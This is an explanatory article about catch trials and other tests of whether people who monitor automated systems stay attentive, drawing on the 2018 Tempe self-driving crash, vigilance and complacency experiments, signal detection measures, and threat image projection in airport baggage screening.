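# Catch trials and other tests of whether people monitoring automated systems stay attentive

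## What people who monitor automation miss, and why normal work does not show it

A catch trial is an event with a known right response that a tester plants in someone's work to find out whether the person notices it. Older studies call it an artificial signal. Catch trials matter most for people who monitor machines that seldom fail, such as pilots on autopilot, control-room staff and the safety drivers of self-driving test cars. They spend most of a shift with nothing to correct. Until the machine fails, someone who has stopped checking it gets the same results as someone who checks it carefully.

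One such job was operating an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, drove itself around a fixed route. The operator sat in the driver's seat and had to watch the road and the system, and take over in an emergency. On the evening of March 18, 2018, the car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reviewed the operator's history. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a performance reward in the last quarter of 2017. The company gave the reward for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which a supervisor could judge without knowing where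 she looked while the car drove.

A camera inside the car recorded where the driver looked. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down at the bottom of the center console, and her phone was streaming a television show. On the first loop of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, without incident, on the same section of road where the crash happened about 23 minutes later. On the second loop, she looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start a response that prevented the crash. If the trip had ended after the first loop, the company would have recorded an uneventful lap, just as it would have for a driver who never took her eyes off the road. Supervisors could have watched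 the video, but they told investigators that they rarely did.

When failures are rare, an operator who misses many of them can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose that a machine fails in one shift out of 1,000, and that one operator catches 95 percent of failures while a colleague catches half. After 200 shifts, the first operator has about a 99 percent chance of having missed no failures, and the colleague still has about a 90 percent chance.

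### Complacency, bias, fatigue and time on watch

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than it needs, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Definitions vary, but they generally require that a person is monitoring an automated system, that the person checks it less often than some standard demands, and that performance visibly suffers.

The last of these causes trouble because, if only a missed failure counts as evidence, the Tempe operator was complacent on her second loop but not on her first, although she behaved in much the same way on both. Some researchers therefore prefer to compare how often a person checks with how often the task requires it, whether or not anything goes wrong. The task may not require constant watching, since it can be sensible to look away some of the time when a machine is very reliable and other work is waiting.

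*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. In a 1993 laboratory experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed that people are worse at catching a machine's failures when it fails less often. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of complacency and also a clear case of deliberate engagement in distraction. I see no conflict, since after dozens of uneventful trips a driver could easily come to believe that using a phone does no harm.

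Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of checking the available information. It leads to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person acts on bad advice. In June 1995 the *Royal Majesty*, with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where her watch officers thought she was, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The NTSB blamed, among other things, the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system and the second officer's failure to act after several cues had indicated that the ship was off course. Complacency is mainly about how seldom people look, while automation bias is mainly about how they interpret the evidence in front of them, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats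 the two as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

Fatigue is a separate problem, because a tired person also does worse at tasks that involve no automation. The NTSB ruled out fatigue in the Tempe crash. The operator had the opportunity to sleep for 7 hours before the day of the crash and for more than 12 the night before that, and she had been driving for only about 45 minutes.

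The case does not fit the vigilance decrement either, the fall in detection of rare signals as time on watch grows. The camera recorded her attending to something in the console before the car left the company's site, and her longest look away came roughly 15 minutes after the car reached the public road.

### Mackworth's clock test

Research on the vigilance decrement began with British airborne radar operators in the Second World War. While searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, they missed more echoes on their screens as a watch went on, despite long training and strong motivation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

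Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a plain white dial. A pointer moved round it one step every second and occasionally jumped two steps, which the participant had to report. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 jumps in 20 minutes, or about one movement in a hundred. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the National Academies volume *Workload Transition*, reports that accuracy had fallen by about 10 percent after half an hour and declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

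A half-hour break restored performance, and so did a telephone call, though accounts differ on why the call worked. Shalev describes a sharp improvement after a message encouraging participants to try harder. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, attributes the call's effect to the interruption and reports that urging people to be attentive had no effect.

Mackworth could plot the decline because he had set every jump himself and knew how many there were. On patrols over the Bay of Biscay, nobody knew how many submarines there were to detect, and the log did not show the ones that tired operators missed.

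### Hits, misses and false alarms

An item either needs a response or does not, and the operator either responds or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. For a screener who inspects X-ray images of baggage, flagging a bag that contains a prohibited item, such as a knife, is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a harmless bag is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of bags with prohibited items that the screener flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags flagged.

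During ordinary work, staff search only the bags that the screener flags, so they learn which flags were hits and which were false alarms. Among the bags that the screener passes, they cannot tell misses from correct rejections. Without a count of the misses, nobody can calculate the hit rate.

Even a known hit rate is weak evidence of a screener's ability by itself, because a screener can reach 100 percent by flagging every bag. Signal detection theory therefore distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person tells targets from harmless items, from the response criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. The criterion is called liberal if the person reports on slight evidence and conservative if they wait for more.

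Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, used instructions to shift the criterion. They gave 31 professional screeners 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. The screeners decided as they would at work for half of the test, and for the other half they were told to pass a bag only if they could recognize every object in it as harmless. Ten screeners hardly changed their behavior, and the table gives averages for the other 21.

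| Prohibited items | Instruction | Hit rate | False alarm rate | $d'$ | $d_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known from training | Normal | 0.79 | 0.09 | 2.25 | 2.03 |
| Known from training | Liberal | 0.90 | 0.25 | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| New to the screeners | Normal | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.63 | 1.28 |
| New to the screeners | Liberal | 0.71 | 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.19 |

Under the normal instruction, the screeners flagged 9 percent of harmless bags and found 79 percent of the familiar items but only 58 percent of the new ones, a gap that reflects sensitivity. The liberal instruction made them more willing to say "target". They found 90 percent of the familiar items but also flagged a quarter of the harmless bags, which meant more bags to search.

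The usual measure of sensitivity is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For the first row, $z(0.79)$ is about 0.81 and $z(0.09)$ about −1.34, so $d'$ comes to 2.15. (The table has 2.25 because it averages the screeners' individual values.) A pure change of criterion should leave $d'$ where it was. Here it fell for both kinds of item, although eye tracking gave no sign that the screeners were searching differently. Anyone who relied on $d'$ would have concluded that the liberal instruction made them worse at the job.

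The likely reason is that $d'$ assumes equal spread in the evidence from harmless bags and from bags with targets. Prohibited items vary in difficulty, which widens the second spread. The alternative in the last column allows for this:

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\bigl[z(\text{hit rate}) - s\,z(\text{false alarm rate})\bigr].$$

Here $s$ is the spread for harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with targets, and the table uses $s = 0.6$. The change of instruction made no significant difference on this measure. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting $d_a$ with $s = 0.5$ alongside $d'$ when a study has only one hit rate and one false alarm rate per person.

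Researchers have used the same tools to study the vigilance decrement and have disagreed since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory found that people on a long watch became more conservative and Mackworth and Taylor found that their sensitivity fell. *Vigilance and Target Detection* mostly supports the first view and limits real losses of sensitivity to very demanding tasks. But a person may also stop attending to the display. Hits and false alarms then drop together, which, as *The vigilance decrement* points out, is hard to tell apart from a more conservative criterion combined with lower sensitivity. This third explanation is probably the most important one for complacency. The Tempe operator was looking at something else, and nothing suggests that she was bad at recognizing pedestrians or reluctant to brake for them.

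### Four ways of finding out

After the crash, an outside review that Uber commissioned advised the company to make periodic, unannounced checks on its operators. Such checks can take several forms, which measure different things.

The catch trials defined earlier are planted events. Because the tester knows how many were planted, they measure the share of events a person detects (the hit rate), which ordinary work does not show. The two invented operators above, whose records would probably match for years, would on average catch 19 and 10 out of 20 planted failures. In psychophysics, the study of how sensation relates to physical stimuli, "catch trial" usually means a trial with *no* signal, which measures how often people report one anyway (the false alarm rate). Planting events also makes targets more common than they are in real work, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets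 are rare (the prevalence effect).

In a covert test, someone tries to carry a real or dummy prohibited item through a working checkpoint without warning the staff. This also measures detection, but by the checkpoint as a whole. If the item gets through, the fault may lie with the screener, the X-ray machine, or a colleague who searched the bag.

Other checks demand a response. A vigilance device, for instance, requires the operator to act at intervals, and raises an alarm or stops the machine if the operator does not. This measures responsiveness, and the Tempe crash shows that an operator can be responsive without watching the road. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the operator that its driving system was disengaging. She took the wheel 3 seconds later, logged the event on the tablet and switched the system back on. This showed that she would answer a prompt, but the car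 gave her none for the pedestrian until a fraction of a second before the impact.

Finally, an employer can observe the operator with a camera on the face, an eye tracker or sensors on the body. These measure bodily state directly, such as where the eyes point or whether they are closed, but the employer has to infer whether the operator detected anything. That inference can be wrong in either direction. When Sterchi and colleagues tracked screeners' eyes under the normal instruction, they recorded a look at the prohibited item in 74 percent of the images with new items, but the screeners reported only 58 percent of those items. For familiar items under the liberal instruction, they again recorded a look in 74 percent of images, but the screeners found 90 percent of the items.

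## Planted failures in laboratory studies of complacency

Psychologists who study automation complacency program an automated aid to miss certain problems on a schedule, give participants other work to do, and count how many of the misses the participants catch. Each planted miss is a catch trial, so the count gives a hit rate.

### The multitask experiment

The standard planted-failure experiment comes from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They did two tasks by hand, keeping a drifting marker on its target (tracking) and keeping the fuel tanks at the right level (fuel management). An automated routine monitored the engines for malfunctions. When it missed one, the participant was supposed to notice and respond.

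The experimenters set the routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it caught. It stayed at about 88 percent or about 56 percent for some participants and switched between the two every 10 minutes for others. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, participants caught 82 percent of the routine's failures when its reliability varied and only 33 percent when it was constant. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Participants who only had to monitor caught nearly all the failures under either pattern, so the failures were easy enough to see for anyone who was looking. The others probably missed them because they were busy with the tracking and fuel tasks.

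The change in reliability itself probably helped, since someone who has just watched the automation perform badly for ten minutes has a reason to keep looking. Overall quality doesn't explain the difference, because the variable routine caught about 72 percent of malfunctions on average, which puts it between the two constant ones. The level of reliability matters too. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes another experiment by the same group in which people caught a smaller share of failures when the automation was more reliable.

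Gawron also reports a version in which some participants monitored the engines without automation while still doing the tracking and fuel management. They caught 70 percent of the malfunctions. Participants with the automated monitor caught less than 40 percent, and pilots less than 60 percent. Since people doing all three tasks without automation still missed nearly a third of the malfunctions, the harm from automation should be measured from 70 percent rather than from 100.

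### An experiment that found no complacency

Four years earlier, Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had looked for the same effect and not found it. Forty students sat for two hours at a simulated radar console that showed 16 aircraft on two flight paths. Sometimes three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which was easy to see. At other times two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which was much harder to notice because the student had to keep comparing numbers across the screen.

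Half of the students had a computer aid that flagged matching altitudes with a message in the corner of the display. The aid missed two of the 24 matching pairs, one about 15 minutes into the session and one in the last 10 to 15 minutes. It was therefore about 92 percent reliable, slightly better than the best routine in the 1993 experiment.

The 20 students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 events it missed, and the 20 without it caught 36 of the same 40. The aid slowed people down on its first miss, which they noticed after an average of 28.2 seconds, compared with 14.1 seconds for the unaided group. By the last miss, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant.

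Groups of 20 are too small to rule out a sizable effect, though. Every undetected event in either group fell in the last half hour, so 15 of the 20 aided students caught the final miss and 16 of the 20 unaided students caught the same event. That difference of 5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 26 points.

The usual explanation for the conflict with the 1993 result is that these students had no competing tasks and could give the screen their full attention. The 1993 participants also did very well when they had no other tasks. The layout of the task may have helped too. The students had no aid for finding the Xs, which appeared in the same place as the altitudes, so they had to keep looking at the altitudes as they searched. They never missed an X and found them as quickly at the end as at the beginning, which Thackray and Touchstone took as a sign that scanning had held steady.

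Thackray and Touchstone thought motivation might explain their result. They had told the aided students that the aid would miss a few conflicts and that an important part of the job was to back it up, and in their experience students took these simulations seriously. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of motivation from that of having no competing tasks. The second explanation has more evidence behind it, because the 1993 experiment compared people with and without competing tasks.

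Studies of manual and automatic control had already produced similarly conflicting results in the 1970s. Gawron describes a study by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft. They missed some failures on the axis they steered by hand but none on the axis the autopilot controlled. Kessel and Wickens found the opposite in a simpler tracking task, where people noticed failures faster and more accurately while steering. Rouse suggested in 1981 that steering helps if it supplies cues to the failure and leaves people enough attention to use them, and otherwise just adds work. If so, the demands on a person's attention matter at least as much as whether a machine is in control.

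### How often the automation should fail

An experimenter needs many failures of the aid to score one person precisely. If someone's true hit rate is 50 percent, a test with 20 failures gives a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. With an aid that catches 88 percent of malfunctions, producing 20 failures takes about 170 malfunctions, or roughly one every 43 seconds in two hours of testing.

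Nothing in real aviation behaves like this. An engine monitor that missed one malfunction in eight would not survive certification, and with the machine in the earlier example, which failed in one shift out of 1,000, an operator would need 20,000 shifts to meet 20 failures. The unrealistic rate also changes the behavior under study, because each failure that a participant catches is a reminder that the aid cannot be trusted. Experiments with frequent failures therefore probably understate how complacent people become with good equipment. The 1989 experiment gives a hint of this, as the aid's first miss was the only one that found the students significantly slower than the unaided group. All of them caught it, so by the end they knew from experience that the aid could fail. (The unaided students had also slowed down by then, and this accounts for most of the narrowing.)

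Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, planted only one failure in a 30-minute session. One group did all three flight tasks, a second only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. Only about half of the people in the first group caught the failure. That group did worse than people who watched for engine malfunctions under manual control, so the effect does not depend on the automation being implausibly unreliable.

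More of the multitask participants caught the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than when it came in the last 10. Some of this decline may be the ordinary vigilance decrement rather than growing trust in a machine that had worked perfectly until then, because the simple vigilance task showed the same decline. The people who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late.

### What one failure can show

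With one trial per person, a hit rate of 50 percent is a reasonable estimate for the group, and its precision depends on how many people took part. But it doesn't show how individuals differ, because the expected rate is the same whether everyone has an even chance of catching a failure or half of them always catch it and the other half never do.

A second planted failure would show whether everyone has an even chance of catching a failure or half the group always catches them and the other half never does. In the first case, about a quarter of the group would catch both failures, a quarter would catch neither, and half would catch one. In the second, half would catch both and half neither. But people who caught the first failure now know that the machine can fail, so the second trial does not repeat the measurement under the same conditions.

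The same limit applies to a supervisor who wants to judge one operator. Suppose the supervisor doesn't know which of the previous section's two invented operators is on shift, the one who catches 95 percent of failures or the one who catches 50 percent. If the operator catches a planted failure, the chance that it is the better one rises from 50 percent to only about 66 percent. A miss is stronger evidence and lowers the chance to about 9 percent, but the supervisor can calculate this only if there are just two kinds of operator and their hit rates are known. Otherwise, a single miss could come from a careful person who happened to be looking elsewhere.

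Detection also depends on which failure a study plants. Gawron describes a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues in which pilots missed 39 of 216 failures where the autopilot went dead, but 5 of 216 where it drifted steadily off course. Adding a caution light reduced the misses. If a study plants the same single failure for every participant, the hit rate reflects how noticeable that failure is as well as how attentive the participants are. Thackray and Touchstone guarded against this by having the aid miss one pair of conflicts for half of the aided students and a different pair for the rest.

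### Longer exposure and a failure on the road

A half-hour session is also short compared with the months that people spend with a real system. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand and monitored several displays for failures. They also tested whether people would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. Monitoring got worse as the system became more reliable, as participants gained experience with it, and as the displays demanded more thought.

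The effect of experience is the most important of these for real workplaces. Here, more time with the system made participants worse at monitoring it, not better, as would be expected if they missed failures only because they were new to the job. Participants also trusted the system more when it was more reliable, which fits the idea that trust leads people to look less. But reliability could have raised trust and lowered monitoring separately, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

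De Waard and colleagues extended the method to a driving simulator in 1999. Twenty people drove both an ordinary car and one that steered itself along an automated highway in a platoon, a line of cars traveling close together. In the emergency condition, the driver's car led the platoon, and the automation failed to control its speed properly. Unless the driver took over, the car would end up 0.1 meters from the vehicle in front. In *Automatisch rijden*, a later lecture on automated driving, De Waard reports that 50 percent of drivers never responded. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* adds that another 14 percent responded too late.

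The failure rate depends on how those late responses are scored. It is 50 percent if only the drivers who did nothing are counted, and 64 percent if the late ones are included. In the 1989 radar experiment, a conflict stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, and a student who noticed it after 80 seconds still scored a hit. The aided students' first responses were slower on average and heavily skewed toward long times, so a shorter deadline could have turned some of their hits into misses and perhaps removed the null result. The deadline should come from the task, as it does on the highway, where a response is useless after the gap has closed.

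A driver who does nothing may still have noticed the danger. Participants gave the emergency the highest risk ratings of any condition, so some of them may have watched the gap close while expecting the car to brake. That would be closer to automation bias than to complacency, but the brake pedal record looks the same in both cases.

### Automation that degrades silently

In all of these experiments the machine fails at a definite moment. But a machine can also get slightly worse without warning and stay that way. Its errors then look like the ones the operator has always seen but happen more often.

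Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed an experiment of this kind in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. They first completed at least 60 training trials to learn the aid's reliability, which was either 75 or 90 percent. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked the aid's individual answers and had to press a "Failure" button as soon as they judged that the aid had become permanently less reliable. Each person completed 12 such scenarios.

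People were slow to report a change. According to the fitted model, a typical participant had only about a 14 percent chance of reporting even the 10-point loss by trial 20. The table gives the corresponding chances by trial 100, calculated from the model's coefficients.

| Reliability in training | No loss | 5-point loss | 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 90 percent | 9% | 55% | 94% |

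Tan and colleagues express the results as thresholds, meaning the loss of reliability at which half of the reports would have been made. By trial 100, the threshold was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75 percent and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90 percent. On this measure, people who began with the better aid needed more evidence that something had gone wrong.

But the reports in the no-loss column are false alarms. People who began with the 75 percent aid had a 31 percent chance of reporting a decline that never happened, and this readiness to report lowers their threshold. If reports of a 5-point loss count as hits, $d'$ is about 1.0 for the 75 percent aid and about 1.5 for the 90 percent aid. People with the more reliable aid were therefore better at telling a real decline from none, and their threshold was higher because they used a more conservative criterion.

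Much of the advantage of starting with a more reliable aid is probably statistical. If errors fall at random, an aid that is 90 percent reliable makes about 10 errors in 100 trials, give or take 3, and a 5-point drop in reliability adds 5 more. An aid that is 75 percent reliable makes about 25 errors, give or take 4, so the same 5 extra errors are harder to detect. Even a person who counted every error would often misjudge whether reliability had dropped. These participants also knew that a decline was possible and had a button for reporting it. An operator who has not been warned and checks only some of the machine's answers would presumably take longer to notice a decline.

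### Whether a missed failure proves complacency

Most of these studies infer complacency from misses and delays. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that this inference is unsound. They wrote that to call behavior complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article about accident investigation).

They reason that an operator with several displays cannot watch them all at once and has to sample. The operator should look more often at displays where trouble is frequent or serious, and only occasionally at one that is almost always in order. Even at the best possible sampling rate, the operator will sometimes be looking elsewhere when that display fails, and will miss the failure without having done anything wrong. To show complacency, a researcher would have to show that the operator looked less often than the best rate requires.

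A small calculation, which is an illustration and not Moray and Inagaki's own model, gives an idea of how many failures a blameless operator might miss. Suppose that the operator looks at the display at irregular moments, $r$ times per second on average, and that each look costs $c$ because it takes attention from other work. The automation fails $\lambda$ times per second on average, each failure stays visible for $T$ seconds, and each missed failure costs $C$. The chance of missing a given failure is $e^{-rT}$, so the total cost per second is

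$$c\,r + \lambda C e^{-rT}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives the best rate of looking, at which

$$e^{-rT} = \frac{c}{\lambda C T}.$$

The left-hand side is the share of failures that the operator misses, and it grows as failures become rarer. Suppose an operator loses 1 point for each look and 100 for each missed failure, and a failure stays visible for 10 seconds. If the machine fails every 200 seconds on average, the best policy is to look about every 6 seconds, which misses 20 percent of failures. If it fails every 600 seconds on average, the best policy is to look about every 20 seconds, which misses 60 percent. An experimenter who counted only misses would call the second operator complacent, although both operators follow the best policy.

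This is a serious problem for any study that compares machines of different reliability and reports only hit rates, but it explains the 1993 result less well. The constant routine at the lower reliability level missed about 44 percent of malfunctions, while the variable routine missed about 28 percent on average. Operators who sampled at the best rate would have checked the less reliable constant routine more often and caught a larger share of its failures. But the constant groups taken together did far worse than the variable group, which suggests that operators were not simply adjusting how often they looked to the failure rate.

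Moray and Inagaki's separate complaint about blame has some support. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation, built on networks of simple connected units, that reproduces the basic complacency effect and the benefit of variable reliability. Such a network cannot be lazy, so the same pattern in people need not come from laziness.

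The best way to answer the main objection is to count how often a participant looks at the readings and compare that count with a norm stated in advance. Experimenters can count looks with an eye tracker, or by hiding each reading until the participant presses a key to see it. A participant who looks as often as the norm requires but still misses a failure was unlucky rather than complacent.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, worked out such a norm for a multitask flight simulation with one automated task. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the best way of sampling is the same however reliable the automation is. When they applied the model to existing data, they found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the norm,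 which looks like complacency. But these participants became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this inconsistent with complacency, which should make monitoring worse as trust builds. The participants may instead still have been learning how to divide their attention.

Their norm differs from the illustration above, in which operators should check a more reliable machine less often. That result depends on the assumption that looks are irregular. An operator who could space looks evenly should look every 10 seconds in both of the cases above, and would catch every failure. This remains the best policy until failures become rarer than one in 1,000 seconds, when it becomes better not to look at all. A finding of complacency can therefore depend on details such as how regularly a person can be expected to look, and studies should state these details along with their hit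 rates.

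## How catch trials are run in live work: threat image projection at airports

Unlike in a laboratory, a failure planted in live work can delay customers, hide a real emergency or cause one. Airports have worked on these problems since the 1990s with threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts stored images of weapons or bombs into live X-ray images of baggage and records the screener's response. Screeners at ordinary checkpoints search the images themselves rather than supervise a machine that does it. But real bombs are so rare that normal work cannot show whether a screener is still looking, and employers have the same difficulty with people who monitor reliable automation.

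### From the library to the score

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues give the most detailed account of a working program in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They analyzed about 1.2 million catch trials from the cabin baggage checkpoints at a European airport, where 728 screeners worked at some point between July 2015 and June 2019.

Each trial uses an image from a library of stored threat images. The airport had one library for X-ray machines that show a bag from a single angle and another for machines that show it from two, with about 1,000 images in each. Some 60 to 65 percent of the images showed improvised bombs, and most of the others showed guns and knives. Every object appeared in four images, taken from different angles, so each library covered about 250 objects. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of the images each year.

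Screeners at this airport rotated between four positions at the checkpoint, usually about every 20 minutes. Each screener logged in at the X-ray position with a personal ID so the software could match each response to the right person. The software chose a few of the passing bags at random, picked a threat image from the library for each, and placed it at a random position in the image of the bag.

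The fake threat has to look as if it was in the bag when the bag was X-rayed. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) write in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that to get the color and brightness right, the software must account for the material and density of both the threat and whatever overlaps it. A gun behind a laptop, for instance, should look different from the same gun behind a shirt. The software must also process the threat and the bag the same way, for example by sharpening the edges of both equally.

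A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and immediately learns whether the software planted it. If it did, the fake disappears and the screener must inspect the image of the real bag again. If it did not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe a message that alerts screeners to a miss if they have not reported a planted threat within a set time. The software records each trial as a hit or a miss, and airports often calculate each screener's hit rate every six months.

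Airports typically plant threats in 1 to 4 percent of bags. This airport planted them in 2.9 percent, or about one bag in 34. The average screener had 345 catch trials in half a year, which implies about 12,000 bags per screener. Because screeners see so many bags, airports can collect hundreds of trials per person at a fairly low rate, whereas the laboratory experiments on complacency had to make the automation fail implausibly often to collect many. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 trials were enough to rank screeners roughly, provided that the images were hard enough.

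### Projected threats and whole-bag images

At cabin checkpoints, the software usually adds an image of a threat, called a fictional threat item, to the X-ray image of a real bag in the machine. Other systems insert a stored image of an entire bag with a threat already in it, called a combined threat image, between the images of real bags. Hofer and Schwaninger studied a system of this kind for hold (checked) baggage. Cabin systems probably add threats to real bags partly because a screener sitting beside the machine might notice an image with no matching bag.

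Testers can measure false alarms properly only with whole-bag images. When the software projects a threat into a passenger's bag, the trial always contains a target, so the screener can only hit or miss. To measure false alarms, the tester needs a bag known to be harmless. With whole-bag images, the tester can insert a stored bag that contains nothing prohibited and count how often screeners flag it.

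Alarms on ordinary passengers' bags are a poor measure of false alarms, even though hardly any of those bags contain a weapon, because screeners also flag bags for other good reasons, such as a bottle over the 100 ml limit or a laptop left inside. The system that Buser and colleagues studied gave only the total number of real bags flagged, so it counted these cases together with false alarms. An airport could separate them by recording the reason for every alarm and the result of every search, but it would then depend on screeners to report their reasons accurately.

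Without a false alarm rate, a high TIP score is ambiguous, because a screener can raise it simply by flagging more bags.

Another advantage of whole-bag images is that staff can examine each one in advance and discard those that look artificial or are too easy or too hard, while a projected threat appears in a bag that nobody has checked. But projection makes better use of a library, because the same stored gun looks different in every new bag. A whole-bag image is identical each time, so screeners may come to remember it. The screeners at the European airport each saw about 690 trials a year, drawn from two libraries of about 1,000 images each. If the software used all the images equally, a screener would have seen a particular one only about once in three years, and in a different bag each time.

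### The FAA's test plan

In the United States, the Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990 directed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to pay more attention to the people who operate security equipment. The FAA began developing computer-based training for screeners, along with TIP to test and train them on the job. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes how the FAA planned to test whether TIP worked.

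The CTX 5000 scanned checked baggage with X-rays and computed tomography, which shows an object in slices. It raised an alarm when it found a possible explosive. It flagged far more bags than staff could search by hand, so a screener looked at the images of each flagged bag and either cleared it or declared it suspect. This job resembles monitoring automation more than ordinary cabin screening does, because the screener judges a machine's alarms.

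The FAA wanted TIP to improve and maintain screeners' ability to detect bombs, and to measure how well each screener performed. Cormier and Fobes expected detection to deteriorate without TIP. Screeners who never see a bomb forget how to examine an image for one. They also become reluctant to declare a bag suspect, because nearly every bag they flag turns out to be harmless and the false alarm is likely to have unpleasant consequences for them.

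InVision, the manufacturer, modified the scanner to insert whole-bag images along with the matching machine alarms. The pilot test involved four experienced screeners in San Francisco. They would see an inserted image every 75 bags on average, at intervals of 50 to 100 bags. Eighty percent of the images would contain a bomb, and the rest would show harmless bags that had set off the machine's alarm.

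The main test would follow 10 to 15 newly trained screeners in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila. After eight hours of work without TIP, they would take a separate test of 30 stored alarms, half of them real. They would then work with TIP for about two weeks, at roughly five images a day, and take a second test with new images. For the next two months they would see only two images a day, to test whether the lower rate preserved any benefit.

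Cormier and Fobes planned to judge individual ability from the two separate tests because they saw several problems with scores from live work. A supervisor sometimes helped a screener decide about an alarm. The images each screener saw also depended on who was on duty when they appeared, so some screeners would face harder images than others. The separate tests avoided both problems, but Cormier and Fobes acknowledged that the high share of threats in them could affect how readily screeners declared a bag suspect.

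The plan was also limited by its small number of images, with 60 bomb images and 12 harmless ones in the first two weeks of TIP. If a screener's actual false alarm rate were 25 percent, 12 images would measure it with a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Modern programs run hundreds of trials, over which easy and hard images tend to balance out, so uneven difficulty is largely no longer a problem. However, more trials don't correct for help from a supervisor, and programs that use projected threats still have no false alarm rate.

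### Current rules in Europe

Many countries now require TIP, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and then pass a test in interpreting X-ray images before returning to the job. Some airports also attach their own rewards or penalties to the scores.

In a regulation that built on its first aviation security measures of 2003, the European Commission wrote that the EU should set performance requirements for TIP and consider reviewing them at least every two years, particularly the size of the image library. Some of the EU's requirements for security equipment are classified, and under the European Commission's (2023) consolidated rules, national authorities show these to manufacturers only on a need-to-know basis. The most recent amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing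 Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), changed the requirements for several kinds of equipment but not those for TIP.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2023) shows that the UK kept the EU regulation in its own law after leaving the bloc. The UK's national security program regulates TIP for cabin baggage. The contractor QinetiQ describes its role in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. It supplies the set of threat items, and when another company turns them into a library, QinetiQ reviews the images for the aviation authority and the transport ministry. It also processes the data from UK airports and sends both bodies a monthly analysis. An advantage of this arrangement is that airports don't write the test or have the only copy of the results.

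UK airports may install only approved libraries, which are listed in the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software*. The department revised the list in April 2026 to include libraries for hold baggage, one of them provisionally approved, according to govdiff, a website that tracks changes to government pages. France's list, STAC's *Bibliothèque d’images fictives ou d’images de menaces (TIP)* (2026), already covered both cabin and hold baggage in January. It gives an expiry date for each approval. Approvals for the 2026 libraries from Smiths Detection, a large manufacturer, expire at the end of 2026.

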